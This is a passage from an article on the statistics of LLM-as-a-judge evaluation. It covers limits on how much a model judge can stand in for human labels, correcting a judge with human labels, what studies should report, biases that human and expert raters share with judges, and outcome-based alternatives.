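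In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4 never quite doubled the value of expert labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, judges more than doubled it only when the strongest models evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher than two when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by up to four.

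Later studies mostly support this modest estimate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none of them, even after correction, gave more precise results than the human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest to doing so. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help. In Arawjo's simulations, the gain was about 1.5 times at ρ² = 0.4 and 2.3 times at 0.6. Arawjo advises against using a judge with ρ² below 0.2, which would exclude the judge in the example.

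### What should a study report?

According to recent guidance, human correction is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, uncorrected tests falsely detected a difference about 37% of the time, even though Cohen's κ between the judge and people was 0.81.

Arawjo also gives an example with simulated data in which a developer instructs a chatbot to write more plainly. The true improvement is 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favors longer answers and scores the plain ones 0.08 points lower. With just fifteen human labels per version, the estimate changes to +1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge had seemed reliable because its agreement with the human scores was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

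Arawjo's checklist includes the judge's exact version and prompt, how items were sampled for labeling, details of the human raters, ρ², and the effective number of labels. Researchers should label at least 30 items per condition and must not tune the judge on them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adds the share of ties, the direction of the judge's bias, and comparisons with simple predictors. It also recommends measuring a chosen configuration again on unused data to guard against the winner's curse.

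A self-selection study should report the number of candidates, any relation between the selector and the evaluator, and whether people rated answers before or after selection.

### What if the human raters are biased too?

People also reward length and polish, and they miss errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people catch errors by adding some to one answer in each pair of long factual answers. Three non-expert raters called 18% of the pairs ties on average. On the rest, they chose the answer without the added errors only 76.8% of the time.

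This objection is serious because a bias that human raters share with the selector also inflates the gain they measure. A human win rate above 50% shows that these raters, under these conditions, preferred the selected answers. It supports a claim about quality only if more careful raters would probably agree.

One remedy is to use expert raters. A housing lawyer would catch the wrong notice period in a confident reply to the tenant. But experts are expensive, and *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, warns that a new group of experts would produce different numbers. It also becomes impractical to add newer models once the original experts are no longer available.

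A study can use fewer expert ratings by having ordinary users judge every pair and experts judge a random subset. Prediction-powered inference then corrects the users' verdicts just as it does a model judge's. Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies to users, so the users' verdicts may save only a modest number of expert ratings.

Checking claims against sources helps both people and model judges. Findeis and colleagues gave judges a tool that split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. With the tool, a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, but a judge with Arena-Hard's detailed prompt improved only from 78% to 80%. The tool still relied on a language model to interpret the search results, so some shared errors could remain. Raters could instead receive the relevant passage of law with each pair.

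A study can measure outcomes instead of asking a judge which answer seems better. For example, a developer could randomly give tenants either the selected reply or a random one and record whether the landlord repaired the heating within four weeks. Detecting a rise in completed repairs from 50% to 55% would take about 1,565 tenants per group, because each tenant sees only one reply and much depends on the landlord. The measure would also miss some harms, such as advice that got the heating repaired but led to the tenant losing the lease. Task completion is therefore most useful for requests with a clear goal, and alongside expert checks of the answers.
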